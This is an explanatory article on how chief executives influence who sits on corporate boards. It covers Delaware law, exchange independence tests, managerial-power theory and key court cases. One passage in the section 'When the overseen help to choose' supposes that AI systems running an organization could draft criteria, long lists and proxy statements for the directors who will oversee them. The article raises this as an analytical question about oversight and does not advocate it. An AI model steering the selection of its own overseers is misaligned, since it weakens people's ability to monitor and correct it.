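# Executive Influence over Who Sits on the Board, and What It Would Look Like in an AI-Run Organization

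## What a board does and how its members are chosen

A board of directors is legally responsible for running a corporation. Shareholders, who own the corporation's stock, elect the directors. The directors appoint the executives who run the business day to day, and are supposed to replace them when the business does badly. Executive influence over the board is the effect that a chief executive and close colleagues have on who becomes a director, who stays one, and how freely the directors act. Lawyers and economists have studied this influence in ordinary companies since the 1930s. A newer branch of the subject concerns organizations where AI systems could do most of the management work while people keep the formal power to oversee it, and how those people would be chosen.

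### Shareholders, directors and officers

Most of the law below is Delaware's. *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023), a practice guide for lawyers, focuses on the state because so many companies incorporate there. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, the board either manages the business itself or directs the people who do. A textbook on Open Casebook, a library of free legal teaching materials, states that shareholders do not run the business and that every state has its own version of § 141. Someone who owns 5% of a company cannot change a price or dismiss the chief executive, but she can vote on directors and on a short list of major transactions, and she can sell her shares.

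Directors of a large company meet only now and then, so they delegate nearly everything to officers, led by the chief executive. The board picks the officers, or the company's bylaws (its internal rulebook) set out how to pick them. Chief executives commonly sit on their own boards, and a current or former executive often chairs the board. ISS-Corporate's *Proxy Season 2026* (2026) puts the share of S&P 500 companies with an independent chair at nearly 40%. Delaware requires every director to be a natural person, so neither another company nor software can hold a seat.

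Boards have two jobs, monitoring and advising. As monitors, directors judge the chief executive's performance, set the pay, oversee the accounts and check that the company obeys the law. As advisers, they help management think about strategy, offer expertise that the executives lack and introduce them to useful contacts. The two jobs conflict because directors need the chief executive to talk openly about what is going wrong in order to give good advice, and chief executives have less reason to do that with people who may fire them for it.

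Advising and monitoring both depend on information that management supplies. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers, though the state's guide, *The Delaware Way*, adds that directors should read such reports critically. There are legitimate reasons to give executives some say over new directors, since executives know what advice they need and a board that cannot work with them will advise badly. Any test for improper influence has to distinguish these reasons from a chief executive's preference for lenient monitors.

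### Who makes the rules

In the United States, state corporate law determines who votes, who fills an empty seat, and which decisions a court will undo. Stock exchanges add conditions for the companies they list, including most of the rules about who may sit on a board. The New York Stock Exchange's *Listed Company Manual* requires a majority of directors to be independent, meaning the board has found that they have no significant ties to the company. Section 141 of Delaware's corporate law has no such requirement and allows a board of one.

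The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator, works mainly through disclosure. Its rule in the eCFR, *§ 229.407 (Item 407) Corporate governance*, requires companies to identify which directors and nominees are independent but lets them choose their nominees.

### One seat, from vacancy to vote

When a director of a Delaware company retires between annual shareholder meetings, § 223 of the Delaware Code lets the remaining directors fill the seat by majority vote, unless the company's own documents provide otherwise. If only one director remains, that director can fill it alone. The new director serves until the next election, and so is already on the board when shareholders first vote on them. Holders of 10% of the voting stock can ask the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, to order an early election, but only if the directors in office when the seat was filled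 made up less than a majority of the full board.

The exchange requires the nominating committee to consist entirely of independent directors, to identify candidates who meet criteria the board has approved, and to select the nominees or recommend them to the board. The committee's charter should also give it sole authority to hire and dismiss any search firm and to approve the firm's fees, so that the firm does not work for the chief executive.

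The rule does not keep the chief executive out of the process. The full board, on which he usually sits, sets the criteria and also makes the final choice if the committee only recommends candidates. The rule does not restrict whom committee members talk to either. A chief executive can suggest a name, have lunch with the finalists, or make it known that he could not work with one of them, without the committee breaking the rule.

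Under an SEC rule, a company must tell shareholders what kind of person recommended each new nominee, such as a shareholder, a non-management director, the chief executive, another executive or a search firm, according to FindLaw, a legal reference site. The rule covers only the person who recommended the nominee, so the disclosure would not show whether the chief executive had talked the nominating committee out of other candidates.

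The board's slate is its list of chosen candidates, normally one for each seat. The company sends shareholders a proxy card and a proxy statement, which describes the candidates and the other business of the meeting. A proxy is an authorization for someone else to cast your votes. Few shareholders attend in person, so the cards effectively decide the election. The company's card typically appoints its own officers or directors as proxies, and the company pays for the mailing. The board also sets the record date, which determines who may vote and must fall between 10 and 60 days before the meeting. A shareholder can nominate rival candidates, and if nobody does, the election is uncontested.

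After that, the seat is up for election every year, unless the company has a classified board, which divides the directors into up to three groups and elects one group at a time. Holders of a majority of all voting shares can remove a director between elections. If the board is classified, they also need good cause, unless the company's charter says otherwise.

### Why an uncontested slate almost always wins

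Delaware's default rule is plurality voting, under which the candidates with the most votes take the seats. This is sensible when twelve people compete for ten seats. But when only ten people run for ten seats, any nominee with at least one vote in favor wins, however many shareholders withhold theirs (Reder 2009, *Election of Directors*). If shareholders with 60 million shares take part and withhold the votes of 59,999,999, the one remaining share is enough to elect the nominee.

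*Delaware's Flexible Approach to Majority Voting for Directors* (McBride and Bissell, 2018) contrasts the default plurality rule with majority voting, under which a nominee needs more than half the votes. A company can adopt majority voting in its charter or bylaws, and the board cannot repeal a majority-voting bylaw that shareholders adopted. But under § 141, directors hold office until a successor is elected or until they resign or are removed. An incumbent who fails to get a majority therefore stays on the board, because there is no successor.

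The usual fix is to have directors sign in advance an irrevocable resignation that takes effect if they miss the required vote. Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 216* uses the word "jerry-rig" for this arrangement. Many companies also make the resignation conditional on the board's acceptance, so the other directors decide whether their colleague leaves. If they accept the resignation, they fill the vacancy under § 223, which does not bar them from reappointing the same person.

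In the 2026 voting season, Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on how to vote, counted 63 nominees across its US coverage who failed to get majority support (Castro, Çelikmen and Soro, 2026, *2026 Proxy Season Global Trends*). By August, four of them had left their boards, and boards had rejected the resignations of 11 others. *Director Elections* (Kumar and McGowan, 2026), which covers a shorter period ending on May 15, found 25 nominees below 50%. Only 10 of them lost their elections, because the other 15 sat on boards without a majority standard.

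Failures are also rare. Kumar and McGowan put average support at 95.7% for nominees at companies in the Russell 3000, a broad index of US stocks. Governance Intelligence (2026) reports a median of 98%, based on ISS-Corporate's data. Among board leaders, it reports the lowest figure, 94.1%, for chairs of governance committees, which generally pick the nominees.

Support of 98% doesn't show whether shareholders approve of the nominees or the vote is a formality. A shareholder who thinks a nominee mediocre gains nothing by withholding a vote if no better candidate is on offer, so support would be high whether or not shareholders approved. The lower support for governance chairs is some evidence that investors pay attention and know whom to blame. The vote may also affect who is nominated, if nominating committees drop people they expect to get embarrassingly low support. The 2026 counts show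 only that directors usually stay on the board after shareholders reject them.

Other countries exclude management at an earlier stage. In Sweden the nominating committee is not a committee of the board. The shareholders' meeting decides how to form it, and in practice the largest shareholders each appoint a representative. The Swedish corporate governance code, from which companies may depart if they explain why, bars the chief executive and other executives from the committee and does not let board members form its majority. Unions can also appoint a few directors at all but small companies. A Swedish chief executive can still recommend candidates, but has to persuade mainly shareholders' representatives from outside the board. This may not produce tougher boards, because large shareholders have interests of their own.

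### What a court will look at

Shareholders who think the directors made a bad decision can sue, and in Delaware the result depends heavily on which of two standards the judge applies.

The business judgment rule is the ordinary standard of review. The court presumes that the directors acted properly, and it will not second-guess them so long as a majority had no conflicting interest, they informed themselves with reasonable care, and they acted in good faith. Only gross negligence counts as a failure of care. Suppose the board buys a warehouse for $40 million and it turns out to be worth half that. If the seller had no ties to the directors and they had looked at the material facts, shareholders who sue will lose.

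If a majority of those directors had owned a stake in the warehouse, the presumption would no longer apply. The directors would have to meet the more demanding standard of entire fairness by proving that they reached the deal fairly and that the company paid a fair price. According to Reder and Bakalar (2020), in *Chancery Court Indicates Willingness to Extend M&F to Compensation Award*, a claim that will probably fail at the start under business judgment will probably survive under entire fairness at least until the exchange of evidence, and perhaps until trial.

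The state legislature rewrote § 144 of the code in 2025, and most major deals with a controlling stockholder (one with enough votes or influence to direct the company) can now avoid the demanding fairness review. They need approval, on full information, from either a committee of disinterested directors or a majority of the votes of disinterested stockholders. Deals that take a company private need both. Conflicted deals with an ordinary director or officer can avoid the review in similar ways. *The Delaware Way* is out of date on this point, since it says major deals with a controlling stockholder get the review whatever precautions the parties take. Law firms publish instructions, such as Faegre Drinker's *How to Avoid Enhanced Scrutiny of Transactions Involving Controlling Stockholders* (2022, updated June 2026).

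Whether a court defers to a board's decision depends largely on whether particular directors count as disinterested. Keeping or dismissing a chief executive is normally a business decision, so a court will defer to a board that keeps a failing chief executive merely out of fondness, provided the directors have no money at stake in the outcome.

### When the overseen help to choose

Section 144 also provides that if a person with a material interest in a deal nominated or voted for a director, that fact is not *of itself* evidence that the director is compromised. This is reasonable when directors are considered one at a time, because somebody has to nominate every director, and plenty of chief executives have recommended people who later voted to fire them.

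This is less comforting across a whole board, as an invented example shows. Suppose each seat has ten qualified candidates, four who would act quickly against a failing chief executive and six who would wait. A committee choosing at random picks a quick one 40% of the time. If the chief executive quietly steers the committee away from two of the four, the chance falls to two in eight, or 25%. On a nine-member board filled this way, the probability that quick directors hold a majority drops from about 27% to about 5%. Yet no director owes the chief executive anything or has a tie that an exchange or a court would object to, and each one, examined alone, looks like someone the committee might have picked anyway.

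This kind of influence shows up only in patterns across many seats or many companies, so much of the argument about it is statistical. It also does not require a human chief executive. An organization could have AI systems, including those the new directors will oversee, draft the criteria, draw up the long list, summarize the candidates and write the proxy statement. In either case, the question is what happens to oversight when those being overseen help choose the directors.

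## Managerial power: from Berle and Means to Bebchuk and Fried

Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means gave this question its modern form in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932). An owner who runs his own factory has every reason to run it in his own interest, but many of the largest American companies no longer had such an owner. Thousands of shareholders each held a small fraction of the stock, and salaried executives ran the business. Scholars call such a company a Berle–Means corporation. Cheffins's *The Rise and Fall (?) of the Berle–Means Corporation* traces how ownership and control became separate.

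Berle and Means traced management's influence over the board to the proxy system, in which management appointed the committee that cast absent shareholders' votes. *Boards of Directors as an Endogenously Determined Institution* (Hermalin and Weisbach, 2003) quotes their conclusion that managers "can virtually dictate their own successors".

Shareholders could organize against this, but each has little reason to. If a shareholder with 0.1% of a company spends $1 million to replace a bad board, and the change adds $100 million to the company's value, that shareholder gains only $100,000. The other shareholders get the rest without paying anything. According to FindLaw, challengers can charge their campaign costs to the company only if they win.

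Myles Mace of Harvard Business School asked directors how they behaved once they had their seats, and published the answers in 1971. According to *The Role of Boards of Directors in Corporate Governance* (Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach, 2008), he concluded that directors mainly gave advice, imposed mild discipline and acted in a crisis. The discipline came from executives knowing they would periodically have to appear before a board made up largely of their peers. Boards did dismiss failing chief executives, though often reluctantly.

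Mace's interviews can't show *why* boards behaved this way. A chief executive may have picked people who would not trouble him, or there may have been little to be troubled about in most years. And directors describe their job in flattering terms. In a later survey by Demb and Neubauer, 75% said that they set strategy and overall direction, and 45% that they oversaw top management. (Only about 4% of that sample was American.)

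### The reply from markets

Eugene Fama (1980) accepted that shareholders do not control large companies but argued that this was not a disaster, because other employers watch how executives' companies perform. Fama and Michael Jensen (1983) extended the argument to directors. They separated decision management, which means proposing and carrying out plans, from decision control, which means approving the plans and checking the results. Outside directors are responsible for decision control. Most of them are executives elsewhere, so a reputation for doing it well raises their own market value, and a director who fails to act against a poor chief executive damages that reputation.

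But directors can also benefit from a reputation for not making trouble, as Hermalin and Weisbach point out. A reputation for toughness helps a director win board seats if shareholders choose the directors, but hurts if chief executives do. So Fama and Jensen's mechanism can't settle whether executives control the choice of directors, because it works as they describe only if executives don't.

### A chief executive who is hard to replace

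Hermalin and Weisbach (1998), in *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO*, built the influence itself into a formal model. It runs in this order:

1. The company earns its first profits under the chief executive, and the directors revise their estimate of his ability.
2. They either replace him with someone from a pool of candidates, or bargain with him over his salary and over who will fill vacancies on the board.
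3. The board, as it now stands, decides whether to pay for a closer look at his ability. More independent directors are more willing to do so.
4. If the closer look goes badly for him, the board can still replace him.
5. The company earns its final profits, which on average are higher the abler the person in charge.

As an invented example of what the two sides are bargaining over, suppose directors expect $60 million in profit under the current chief executive and $50 million under a replacement. A closer look at him would either raise the $60 million estimate to $80 million or lower it to $40 million, with equal chances. If the directors look, they keep him after good news and replace him after bad, so the average profit they expect is $65 million, $5 million more than if they don't look. But he would lose his job half the time instead of keeping it for certain, so he wants directors who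 won't look.

Now suppose the CEO has done very well, and the directors expect $80 million from him. A closer look would change that estimate to either $100 million or $60 million. Even at $60 million, he is better than any replacement, so looking closer would not change their decision to keep him, and they have little reason to insist on being able to do it. Losing him would also be expensive, which gives him bargaining power.

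A CEO uses his bargaining power to get friendlier directors as well as more money. Adams and colleagues explain that the directors regard their present degree of independence as about right, so a small move away from it does them almost no harm. If the loss from moving a distance *d* is *cd*², where *c* is a constant, then halving the move cuts the loss to a quarter. Each extra dollar of salary, including the first, costs a full dollar. The board therefore concedes more on independence than on pay.

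Nobody in the model behaves badly. The directors give a valuable CEO influence over who sits on the board so that he will stay. If his performance later declines, that board is less inclined to find out, and his successor inherits it.

The model has done fairly well against data. In their 2003 survey, Hermalin and Weisbach listed eight predictions and judged that five had strong support, among them that boards add independent directors after poor results and become less independent the longer a chief executive stays. They knew of no tests of the other three. *CEO Power and Board Dynamics* (Graham, Kim and Leary, 2017) later found support for one of those, that governance should persist for a long time within a company. In about 87,000 company-years of US board records from 1918 to 2011, companies that began with mostly independent boards on average still had them 30 years later. Within a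 company, independence rose in the year a new chief executive arrived, then fell with each year he stayed, and fell faster after strong results.

That relation vanished once the stock exchanges required majority-independent boards in 2003. But long-serving chief executives then became more likely to also chair the board, so they seem to have used the same bargaining power in another way.

Celentano (2020), in *How do Independent Boards Affect Shareholder Value?*, fitted an extended version of the model to company data and estimated that chief executives capture most of what there is to bargain over. With equal bargaining power, he calculated, board independence would rise by 56%, monitoring would triple, chief executives' average career earnings would fall by 44% and profitability would rise by 3%. A legal minimum number of independent directors would change little. These figures depend on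 the model, including its assumption that shareholders ratify the company's slate, which is more plausible than it sounds given the results of uncontested elections.

### Directors owe their seats to executives

The law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Jesse Fried made the strongest case that this influence costs shareholders money, first with David Walker and then in a 2004 book, *Pay without Performance*. Their opponents held the optimal contracting view, that boards design pay to give executives good incentives at the lowest cost to shareholders. On the managerial-power view, part of executive pay is rent, meaning pay above what shareholders would need to offer. Bebchuk, Fried and Walker (2002) argued in *Managerial Power and Rent Extraction in the Design of Executive Compensation* that optimal contracting alone cannot explain pay, but they did not claim that power explains everything. Their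 argument has four premises.

In *Executive Compensation as an Agency Problem*, Bebchuk and Fried (2003) write that the key to getting a board seat is a place on the company's slate. A seat at one of the 200 largest US companies paid an average of $152,626 in 2001 and also brought prestige and connections. Since the chief executive influences the slate, a director who wants to stay has reason to go along with him on pay, at least while the package is defensible. Most directors own too little stock for lower executive pay to matter to them personally.

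Some of the evidence in the 2002 article is out of date. In 1998 only 27% of companies in the S&P 1500, a broad US index, had fully independent nominating committees, and exchange rules have since made such committees standard. But the premise does not depend on the chief executive having a seat on the committee. Bebchuk and colleagues noted that people generally thought he had considerable influence even without one.

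In 2002 Kevin Murphy, an economist who studies pay, raised the harder case of chief executives hired from outside, who also get generous packages although they have never influenced any director's seat. Bebchuk and Fried answer that directors know the new chief executive will soon have that influence. Directors also want a good relationship with her, and if negotiations collapsed, they would be embarrassed and have to restart the search.

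That is plausible, but it makes the premise harder to test, since directors now have a motive to be generous to any candidate. Outside hiring also matters more than it did, because it has become more common. In a sample of 1,200 CEO hires from 1990 to 1998, 26.5% came from outside the company. Graham and colleagues put the share at around 41% by the mid to late 2000s.

### Executives use the influence

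Bebchuk and colleagues estimate that a chief executive who quietly raised his own pay by $1,000 would lose about $10 in the value of his own shares and options, so he has a motive to do it. The evidence that chief executives act on this motive is mostly correlational. Pay is 20–40% higher where the chief executive also chairs the board, and pay other than salary is 12–14% lower where the largest outside shareholder's stake is twice as big.

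Core, Guay and Thomas, in *Is US CEO Compensation Inefficient*, accept that more powerful chief executives are paid more, but deny that this shows a loss to shareholders. Core had co-written one of the studies behind the 20–40% figure. A board may know that its chief executive has power and write the best contract it can given that power. The bargaining model strengthens this objection, because in it an able chief executive wins both a friendlier board and a higher salary, so the two would move together even if neither caused the other.

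Bebchuk and Fried's best reply relies on evidence from takeover defenses. An executive whose job has become safer should accept lower pay, or at least no increase. But in a sample of 129 companies that adopted such defenses between 1979 and 1987, chief executives already earned above-market pay, and the excess grew after adoption. This comparison is less reliable because the companies chose to adopt the defenses. State anti-takeover laws provide a better test because legislatures imposed them. Chief executives of large companies that these laws protected cut their shareholdings by an average of 15%, although a board concerned with incentives might have made them buy more.

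Competition for talent is an alternative explanation for high pay. In *Executive Compensation*, Edmans and Gabaix analyze assignment models, in which companies compete for executives of differing ability. If the best candidate would add 0.1% more to a company's value than the next best, she is worth an extra $1 million to a company valued at $1 billion and an extra $100 million to one valued at $100 billion. As companies grow, they bid more for the same small difference in ability, so pay can rise even if directors are not weak.

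Bebchuk and Fried agree that pay has tracked company size. They say the rising stock market of the 1990s gave boards a convenient justification for raises even at companies that had done poorly. The assignment models seem to me to better explain why pay at giant companies is so large, but they leave out how directors are selected, so Bebchuk and Fried could be right about the board even if they are wrong about the level of pay.

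### Only outrage and loose markets hold pay back

Optimal contracting does not strictly need tough directors. Easterbrook and Fischel, two of the school's leading lawyers, relied on markets, arguing that a company that overpays its executives becomes a takeover target, pays more for capital or loses ground to competitors. Hermalin and Weisbach asked why, if boards are so bad, the market hasn't improved or replaced them.

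Bebchuk and colleagues respond that market pressure limits bad management far more reliably than it limits excessive pay. If the executives of a $10 billion company take an extra $100 million, the company loses 1% of its value, but Easterbrook himself estimates that a takeover needs a potential gain of about 20%. Competition from other companies is no better a check, because moving money from shareholders to executives doesn't make the factories less productive.

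The remaining constraint on executive pay is outrage, meaning the embarrassment and lost shareholder support that follow when outsiders notice excessive pay. In the 1990s, companies whose shareholders proposed resolutions against executive pay cut their chief executives' annual pay by an average of $2.7 million over the next two years.

Edmans, Gosling and Jenter (2023) surveyed directors and investors for *CEO compensation*. In the working-paper version, 67% of directors said they would sacrifice shareholder value to avoid controversy over pay. The pressure came mainly from shareholders and led to lower pay and more uniform packages. This supports Bebchuk and Fried's claim that fear of outrage limits executive pay. It fits less well with their claim that directors defer to the chief executive, because these directors describe themselves as giving way to investors. But directors are unlikely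 to say they give way to the chief executive, so the survey is weak evidence on that point.

### So executives disguise their pay

If outrage is the main limit on executive pay, executives gain by making their pay look earned. Bebchuk and Fried call this camouflage. Their central example is stock options, which give the holder a right to buy shares at a fixed price. An executive with options therefore profits when the whole market rises, even if he has managed badly. Companies could remove this windfall by tying the purchase price to a market index, but Bebchuk and colleagues found that they almost never did. Pay consultants are another example. They have expertise, but management usually hired them, and they had wide discretion in choosing which companies to use for comparison.

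Edmans and Gabaix concede that traditional optimal contracting models fit such practices badly, which made rent extraction look like the explanation. They argue that newer models capture the chief executive's situation better and predict the observed practices, so the practices need not be inefficient. Bratton points out in *The Academic Tournament over Executive Compensation* that no economic theory specifies the terms of an "optimal" pay arrangement. Without that benchmark, neither side can measure how far a contract departs from the optimum.

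The camouflage premise is hard to test because it can explain both simple and complicated pay packages. Its supporters can attribute a plain, generous package to weak outrage and a complicated one to concealment. A narrower, testable version is that when two kinds of pay cost the company the same, executives with more influence should receive more of the kind that outsiders find harder to see.

### Pay rose while boards became more independent

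The history seems hard to reconcile with the managerial-power theory. Graham and colleagues found that independent directors held about half of board seats from the 1930s to the 1970s, around 60% by the mid-1990s and 75% by 2011. Median pay for chief executives in the S&P 500 rose by roughly 150% between 1992 and 1998. Murphy and Brian Hall argued that executives were losing power in those years, so power could not explain the raises.

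Bebchuk and Fried doubt that executives were losing power, since takeover defenses grew stronger in the 1990s. They argue that pay grew because regulators and investors were urging companies to pay in stock, executives took the options without giving up a matching amount of cash, and shareholders who were getting rich objected less.

These are reasonable answers, but they attribute the largest rise in pay on record mostly to something other than a change in power. In 2005, Hermalin suggested a more surprising explanation, that pay rose partly because boards became more independent. More independent boards monitor chief executives more closely and dismiss them sooner, so chief executives demand more money for a riskier and more demanding job. The trend over time is compatible with each theory, so it can't show which is right.

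Recent pay figures don't help much either, because high pay is not in itself evidence of a weak board and a handful of packages can move the average a long way. Median pay for chief executives rose nearly 6% in 2025, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Median pay for CEOs rose nearly 6% in 2025* (2026). The AFL-CIO, a union federation, reported that average CEO pay in the S&P 500 rose 21% to a record $22.8 million, according to InvestmentNews' *S&P 500 CEO pay hits record $22.8 million* (2026). That average evidently leaves out Tesla's stock award to Elon Musk, valued at $132.3 billion, which would add over $260 million to it when spread across 500 companies.

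In some recent theoretical models, pay packages are inefficient even though boards are perfectly independent and companies compete freely for executives. If these models are right, inefficient pay does not prove that executives have captured the board, and the choice of directors is a better place to look for their influence.

### What the theory predicts about who joins the board

Traditional theories tie board structure to the company's characteristics, such as the scope and complexity of its business, which change slowly. If these theories are right, the kind of director a company looks for should depend little on whether its chief executive is new or has been in office for ten years.

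In the bargaining model, directors become friendlier to the chief executive as he proves himself. A run of bad results should make them less friendly again, because he loses the standing that gave him bargaining power.

Managerial-power theory implies that a chief executive's influence over board seats outlasts good results, because it comes from his position, from directors who already owe him their places, and from the absence of outsiders who could stop him. He should therefore keep getting agreeable nominees even after his record sours. If two companies have similar businesses, similar initial boards and identical results, but only one has a large shareholder, with a 15% stake and an interest in nominations, the chief executive of the other should end up with more agreeable directors, though he is no abler than his counterpart.

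The theory also predicts that directors who joined under the current chief executive will be easier on him than those he inherited, even when both groups pass every formal test of independence. Researchers call the share of directors who joined under him co-option. The theory predicts that a director who haggles over the chief executive's pay will be less likely to keep the seat and will get fewer offers from other boards, whereas Fama and Jensen's argument implies more offers.

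To help distinguish earned from entrenched influence, Graham and colleagues looked at chief executives who died in office or left through serious illness, since boards do not time these events. If a powerful chief executive holds his position because he is exceptionally able, his death should hurt the share price. But over the five days around the announcement, returns were about three percentage points higher at companies that lost a powerful chief executive (one with long tenure, the chairmanship or founder status) than at companies that lost a less powerful one. Investors apparently thought these companies were better off without them. However, a founder's death can also open a company to a takeover, which would raise the share price even if he had run the company well.

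## When a director counts as independent: stock exchange tests and Delaware courts

Regulators and judges have mostly relied on independent directors to limit executives' influence over the board, but they define independence differently. Stock exchanges use a test of formal independence, in which any tie to the company on a fixed list disqualifies a director on every matter. Delaware judges have traditionally looked at contextual independence, asking whether a particular director could decide a particular question impartially, given everything the judges know about her. The same person can pass one test and fail the other, and since 2025 passing the exchange's test has counted for much more in Delaware courts.

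### The exchange tests

The NYSE manual requires the board to find that an independent director has no significant ties to the company, either directly or through any organization she belongs to. Some specific ties disqualify her regardless of what the board thinks. Nasdaq, the other large US exchange, has a similar list of disqualifying ties in its Rule 5605, and the boards of companies listed there must also consider whether any other relationship would interfere with the director's judgment.

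| Tie | NYSE | Nasdaq |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | The director worked for the company in the last three years, or a close relative was an executive officer | Same |
| Pay | The director or a relative received over $120,000 from the company in any 12 months of the last three years, apart from board fees and pensions | Same threshold |
| Business | The director works for a firm (or a relative is an executive officer there) whose payments to or from the company exceeded $1 million or 2% of the firm's revenue, whichever is more, in any of the last three years | The director or a relative is a partner, controlling shareholder or executive officer of the firm, and payments exceeded $200,000 or 5% of the recipient's revenue, whichever is more, in this year or the last three |
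| Audit | The director is a partner or employee of the company's auditor, or worked on its audit in the last three years | The director is a partner of the auditor, or worked on the audit in the last three years |
| Pay committees | In the last three years the director was an executive officer of another company while one of this company's executives sat on its pay committee | Same |

The exchanges differ most in their rules on business dealings. Suppose a supplier with revenue of $60 million sells the company $2 million of parts a year. The NYSE limit for a supplier that size is $1.2 million, so nobody who works for the supplier can be an independent director. Nasdaq's limit is $3 million, so even the supplier's chief executive can be.

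Other ties are allowed under the NYSE's list, and shareholders may not notice them. A director can pass even if the company pays his son $300,000 a year as a salesman, because the pay limit doesn't apply to relatives who are ordinary employees. A director who left an executive job at a supplier last month also passes, because the three-year look-back covers the company's payments to the supplier and not her old job. Having served as interim chief executive doesn't disqualify a director, and neither does owning a large stake. Company gifts to a charity that the director runs don't count as payments, although the company must disclose them if they exceed $1 million or 2% of the charity's revenue in a year.

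The board itself is supposed to catch such cases. When Nasdaq adopted the $120,000 figure, the SEC (2008) pointed out that a board would still have to decide whether a director who received less was independent. But her fellow directors, usually including the chief executive, make that decision. Neither exchange's list covers friendship, who recruited the director, or whether she joined under the current chief executive.

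The NYSE and Nasdaq both require a majority of a company's directors to be independent (Weil, *Requirements for Public Company Boards*, 2026). The NYSE also requires the pay and nominating committees to consist entirely of independent directors. Nasdaq lets a company go without a nominating committee if its independent directors vote among themselves to choose the nominees. Newly public companies get a year to comply, and companies with a majority shareholder are exempt from some of these rules.

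For members of the pay committee, the board must also consider where their income comes from, including any consulting fees, and whether they have an affiliation with the company or its subsidiaries. NYSE commentary adds that the board should consider whether an affiliation creates a direct relationship with senior managers that would impair a member's judgment about their pay. The board only has to consider these factors, whereas the federal rule for audit committees is stricter and bars members from taking any consulting fee from the company.

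### The reforms after 2002

Enron, an energy company, collapsed in December 2001 after hiding debts from its investors. An NYSE committee proposed new listing standards in June 2002, a month before WorldCom, a telephone company, also collapsed. The NYSE (2002) received over 300 comment letters, many asking for more detailed guidance than the committee thought it was its job to give. In the notice that the SEC (2003) published, the exchange said its aims were restoring investor confidence and "empowering and ensuring the independence of directors". The SEC approved the rules on November 4, 2003. The exchange revised the specific tests a year later, and extra conditions for pay committees followed in 2013.

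The rules that Enron inspired would exclude only some of its directors who had conflicts of interest. Most of the directors were outsiders, but a US Senate subcommittee that investigated the board in 2002 found that several had other ties to the company. Enron paid one of them, John Urquhart, $493,914 for consulting in 2000, which would disqualify him today. It paid another, John Wakeham, $72,000 for consulting that year, which is below the limit, so a board today could still find him independent. However, he sat on the audit committee, and the federal rule would now make him give up either that seat or the fee. Enron and its chairman had also given nearly $600,000 to a cancer center whose current and former presidents sat on the board. Today's list of disqualifying ties would not exclude either of them because of those donations.

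### What Delaware judges ask

A claim against a chief executive for harming the company belongs to the company, so normally the board decides whether to sue. A shareholder can sue on the company's behalf (a derivative suit) if the board wrongly refuses or if at least half the directors could not consider the matter impartially. In the second case, lawyers call a demand that the board sue "futile". Many of Delaware's rulings on independence come from disputes over futility, when the shareholder has seen few of the company's documents.

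*Beam v. Stewart* (2004) made it hard to challenge a director's independence on the basis of friendship. Martha Stewart, the television presenter, held over 94% of the votes in her company, and a shareholder wanted the company to sue her over her sale of shares in another company, ImClone. The shareholder argued that Stewart's outside directors were her friends, noting that one had attended a wedding party with her and that a magazine had written about their friendship. The Delaware Supreme Court held that neither these ties nor Stewart's power to vote the directors out was enough to cast doubt on their independence. The shareholder needed facts suggesting that a director would rather risk her reputation than her relationship with Stewart. The court also criticized the shareholder for not first using her legal right to inspect the company's records.

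In *In re Oracle* (2003), the Court of Chancery had reached the opposite result on ties that look no closer. Shareholders accused Larry Ellison, the chief executive of the software company Oracle, and three other directors of selling shares on inside information. The board gave the matter to a committee of two Stanford professors, who recommended dropping the case. One of the accused was also a Stanford professor and had taught one of the committee members, another was an alumnus and a generous donor, and Ellison had given the university millions and was considering giving much more. Neither committee member stood to gain or lose money, but the judge, Leo Strine, thought that people also care about colleagues and institutions, and he refused to defer to the committee.

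The cases came out differently mostly because the burden of proof fell on different sides. Oracle's committee had to prove its independence, whereas in *Beam* the shareholder had to supply facts that cast doubt on the directors' independence. The Oracle defendants later won on the merits, so the committee may well have been right to want the case dropped.

In *Sandys v. Pincus* (2016), the Delaware Supreme Court considered whether directors of the games company Zynga were independent of Mark Pincus, who controlled it and had sold shares before bad news sent the price down. One director and her husband owned a private plane with Pincus, which led the court to infer an unusually close friendship. Two more directors were partners in a venture capital firm with other business ties to Pincus, and Zynga itself had not classified them as independent under Nasdaq's rules. The court thought this omission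 mattered, though it added that Delaware's standard and the exchanges' do not always match.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) concerned Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. To sue on the company's behalf, a shareholder had to cast doubt on the independence of enough of its directors, and the lower court found him one short. The Delaware Supreme Court disagreed about one director, W. J. Rankin. He had risen from assistant to finance chief under the family that ran the company, and the family had led a campaign that raised over $450,000 to name a college building after him. Rankin had once voted against the chief executive on whether to split the roles of chief executive and board chair, but the court said that vote was different from deciding whether to sue him, and ruled for the shareholder.

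It is unclear why co-owning a plane should show more loyalty than years of friendship, but a plane's ownership is registered, so a shareholder can cite it in a complaint. The contextual test of independence is flexible, but its results therefore depend somewhat on which relationships are documented.

### One director, two answers

Ruth Okafor, a hypothetical director of an NYSE company, runs a college with annual revenue of $100 million. The company buys $800,000 of training from the college each year, and two years ago it paid her $90,000 for advice. The chief executive has personally given $5 million for a college building named after her and co-owns a lakeside house with her.

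She passes the exchange's specific tests. The $90,000 is below the $120,000 limit, and the amount for the training is well below the $2 million limit for her college. The gift came from the chief executive, so it isn't a payment by the company, and none of the tests covers the house. If the other directors find no material relationship, she can chair the nominating committee.

Now a shareholder claims that the chief executive sold shares on inside information, and the board has to decide whether to sue him. Before 2025, a Delaware judge would probably have found that Okafor could not decide this impartially, because the house resembles the plane in *Sandys* and the building resembles the one in *Marchand*. The same judge would have had no reason to doubt her if the board were voting on whether to buy a warehouse from a stranger.

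The exchange's test can also wrongly exclude a director. Suppose another director left a job at the company 30 months ago after a bitter quarrel with the chief executive. He won't count as independent for another six months, but he might be the director most willing to sue.

### The 2025 amendment

Senate Bill 21, which Delaware's governor signed in March 2025, made a director's independence under stock exchange rules count in Delaware courts. Under § 144(d)(2) of the Delaware Code, if the board of a listed company has determined that a director meets the exchange's criteria, the court presumes she is disinterested in any deal to which she is not a party. To rebut this "heightened" presumption, a shareholder needs "substantial and particularized facts" showing that the director has a material interest in the deal or a material relationship with someone who does. A family, financial or other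 relationship is material if it "would reasonably be expected to impair the objectivity of the director's judgment".

The clause on directors nominated by an interested person provides that the nomination "shall not, of itself, be evidence" against them. This is close to existing case law, since the court in *Beam* had already refused to infer from Stewart's votes that directors depended on her.

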